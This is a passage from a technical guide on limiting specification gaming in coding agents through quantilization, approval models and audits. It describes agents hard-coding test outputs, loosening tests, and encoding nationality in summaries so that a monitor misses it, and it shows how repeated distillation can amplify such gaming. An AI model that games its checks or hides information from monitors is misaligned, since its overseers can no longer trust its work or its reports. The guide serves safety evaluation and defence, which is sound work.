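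Developers should expect this problem with current models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest, so the choice of base can substantially affect how often this happens.

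When harm builds up over several innocent-looking steps, a judge may find nothing wrong with any of them. For example, it would not count any of the five nudges that publish a password as gaming. Developers can instead compare whole episodes from the base and the quantilized agent, looking for outcomes such as exposed passwords. They can also label what each action does, whether or not it seems wrong. If calls that make data more widely available are ten times as common among selected actions as among base proposals, that is a warning sign, even if each call can be justified.

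Even a careful reader cannot see some multi-step tricks. In the loan experiment, the monitor's penalties for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the ordinary RL agent was encoding nationality in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the encoding by changing the applicant's nationality while keeping the rest of the application and the correct decision the same. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. Developers of a coding agent could similarly rewrite an early comment in neutral words with the same meaning, then check whether the agent's later calls change.

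A base model that behaves worse late in an episode can also go unnoticed, because the base and selected rates may rise together and leave the enrichment unchanged. Developers should therefore sort the base proposals that involve gaming by step number. If 5 of the 8 in the example came from the last 50 of 200 steps, that would be fairly strong evidence of a problem, since at least 5 would fall there by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

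To find the cause, they can also draw proposals late in the base model's own episodes. If gaming is just as common there, long histories are probably causing it, and shorter episodes may help. If it is much rarer, selection is leading the agent into histories where the base model behaves badly, and a larger q may help.

Retraining the approval model to correct its errors can introduce a different failure. Records of which episodes succeeded are a convenient source of training data, but using them makes approval depend more on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by the degree of this dependence. One of the safest methods is to have the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what follows. Delegating the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier because the forecaster may predict a high reward without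 revealing the trick that earns it. Letting the agent finish the task in a simulator loses most of the benefit, and using the final reward from the real environment recreates ordinary RL.

Heath began to test this range of methods with pilot runs in Camera Dropbox, but they were too short to be conclusive. His learned approval was the difference between a prediction of intended behavior and a prediction of cheating.

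When this failure occurs, steps that prepare a trick start to score better. Developers can keep a fixed collection of these steps, such as edits that loosen a test before the agent writes the repair, and rank them against ordinary base proposals after each retraining. If the share of these steps ranked in the top tenth rises from 10 to 40 per cent, their enrichment at q = 0.1 has risen from 1 to 4. Developers can avoid the problem by retraining on labels for single actions from a judge who doesn't know how the episode ended.

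### Repeated distillation

Developers who train a faster model on selected actions may want to repeat the process with the new model as the base. Each round at q = 0.1 can make an action up to ten times as likely as in the previous round, so three rounds allow a density ratio of 1,000 against the original base, even if each new model copies its training data perfectly. Gaming that began with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can then reach 1 in 10.

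The table shows this for the earlier debugging step, with the approval model unchanged throughout.

| Model | Hard-code the outputs | Patch the function | Add a test | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 0.01% | 6% | 3.99% | 90% |
| After round 1 | 0.1% | 60% | 39.9% | 0% |
| After round 2 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| After round 3 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| After round 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

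Three rounds of quantilizing at 0.1 select exactly what one round at 0.001 would. The model's average true approval improves for the first two rounds, which may encourage the developers to continue. An audit against the latest base gives an enrichment of 10 after every round, so nothing seems to change. The enrichment of 1,000 after the third round shows up only in a comparison with the original base.

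Some training methods move the reference on purpose. *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to imitate the best of n samples from a reference copy, then replaces that copy with the trained model and repeats. In its experiments with n at 2 and 4, the reward kept rising, but with a fixed reference it soon levelled off. The paper presents this movement away from the original model as an advantage. If the imitation were perfect, five rounds with n at 4 would allow a density ratio of up to 4⁵, or 1,024, relative to the original model.

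*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, warns that repeatedly updating a model without anchoring it to the initial model concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs and makes it more prone to reward hacking. Replacing the reference model gradually, by averaging old and new models, only slows this down.

The remedy is to keep the original base as the reference, most simply by drawing every round's proposals from it. The developers can still improve the approval model between rounds, and the density ratio never exceeds 1/q.

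If they need the speed of a distilled model, they can check each of its calls against the original. Let P(a) be the probability that the distilled model gives to call a, and b(a) the probability that the original base gives to it. The agent draws a call from the distilled model and accepts it with probability

min(1, b(a)/(q × P(a)))

If the check rejects the call, the agent executes a fresh draw from the original base instead. Accepted draws add at most b(a)/q to the probability of call a, and replacement draws add at most b(a). The density ratio is therefore at most 1/q + 1, or 11 at q = 0.1. Applied to the model after round 3, this check cuts hard-coding from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the agent still patches the function 62 per cent of the time. The original base has to read the history and calculate the probability of one call, which takes much less compute than generating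 100 proposals. Both probabilities must reflect the temperature and truncation that the agent uses.

If developers can recognize bad examples, removing them before training also helps. Cui and colleagues kept their flawed teacher but excluded from training any answers that reached the length limit. This reduced the collapse and raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

### What to show before claiming the guarantee

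Before developers claim that their agent takes at most Tp/q gaming actions per episode on average, they should show that:

1. Every call that reaches the environment goes through selection, including retries, and no single call can contain a whole plan.
2. The proposals come from the base they audited, with the same prompt, temperature and truncation, and the cap on the density ratio holds at every step.
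3. The cap is relative to the original base, even if the agent uses a distilled model.
4. The value of p is an upper confidence limit, not just the observed rate. It comes from base proposals at histories the quantilized agent reaches, including late steps and unfamiliar repositories, and the developers measure it again whenever they change the base, q or the approval model.
5. The judge who labeled those proposals did not learn from the approval model's ratings, and p allows for the share of known tricks that the judge misses.
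6. The rate of gaming among selected actions is consistent with a ceiling of p/q.
7. Tp/q fits the risk budget. In the audit example, the upper limit of 0.8 per cent gives 200 × 0.008/0.1, or 16 gaming actions per episode, so that agent fails.

The bound doesn't cover harm that builds up over several steps, and it doesn't show that the agent is useful. For those claims, developers also need to show that:

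8. Whole episodes from the quantilized agent do not contain more serious harm than the developers will accept, according to a judge who reads all the steps together.
9. The approval model has not learned from how episodes ended.
10. The agent does better than its base on a measure that the approval model does not influence.
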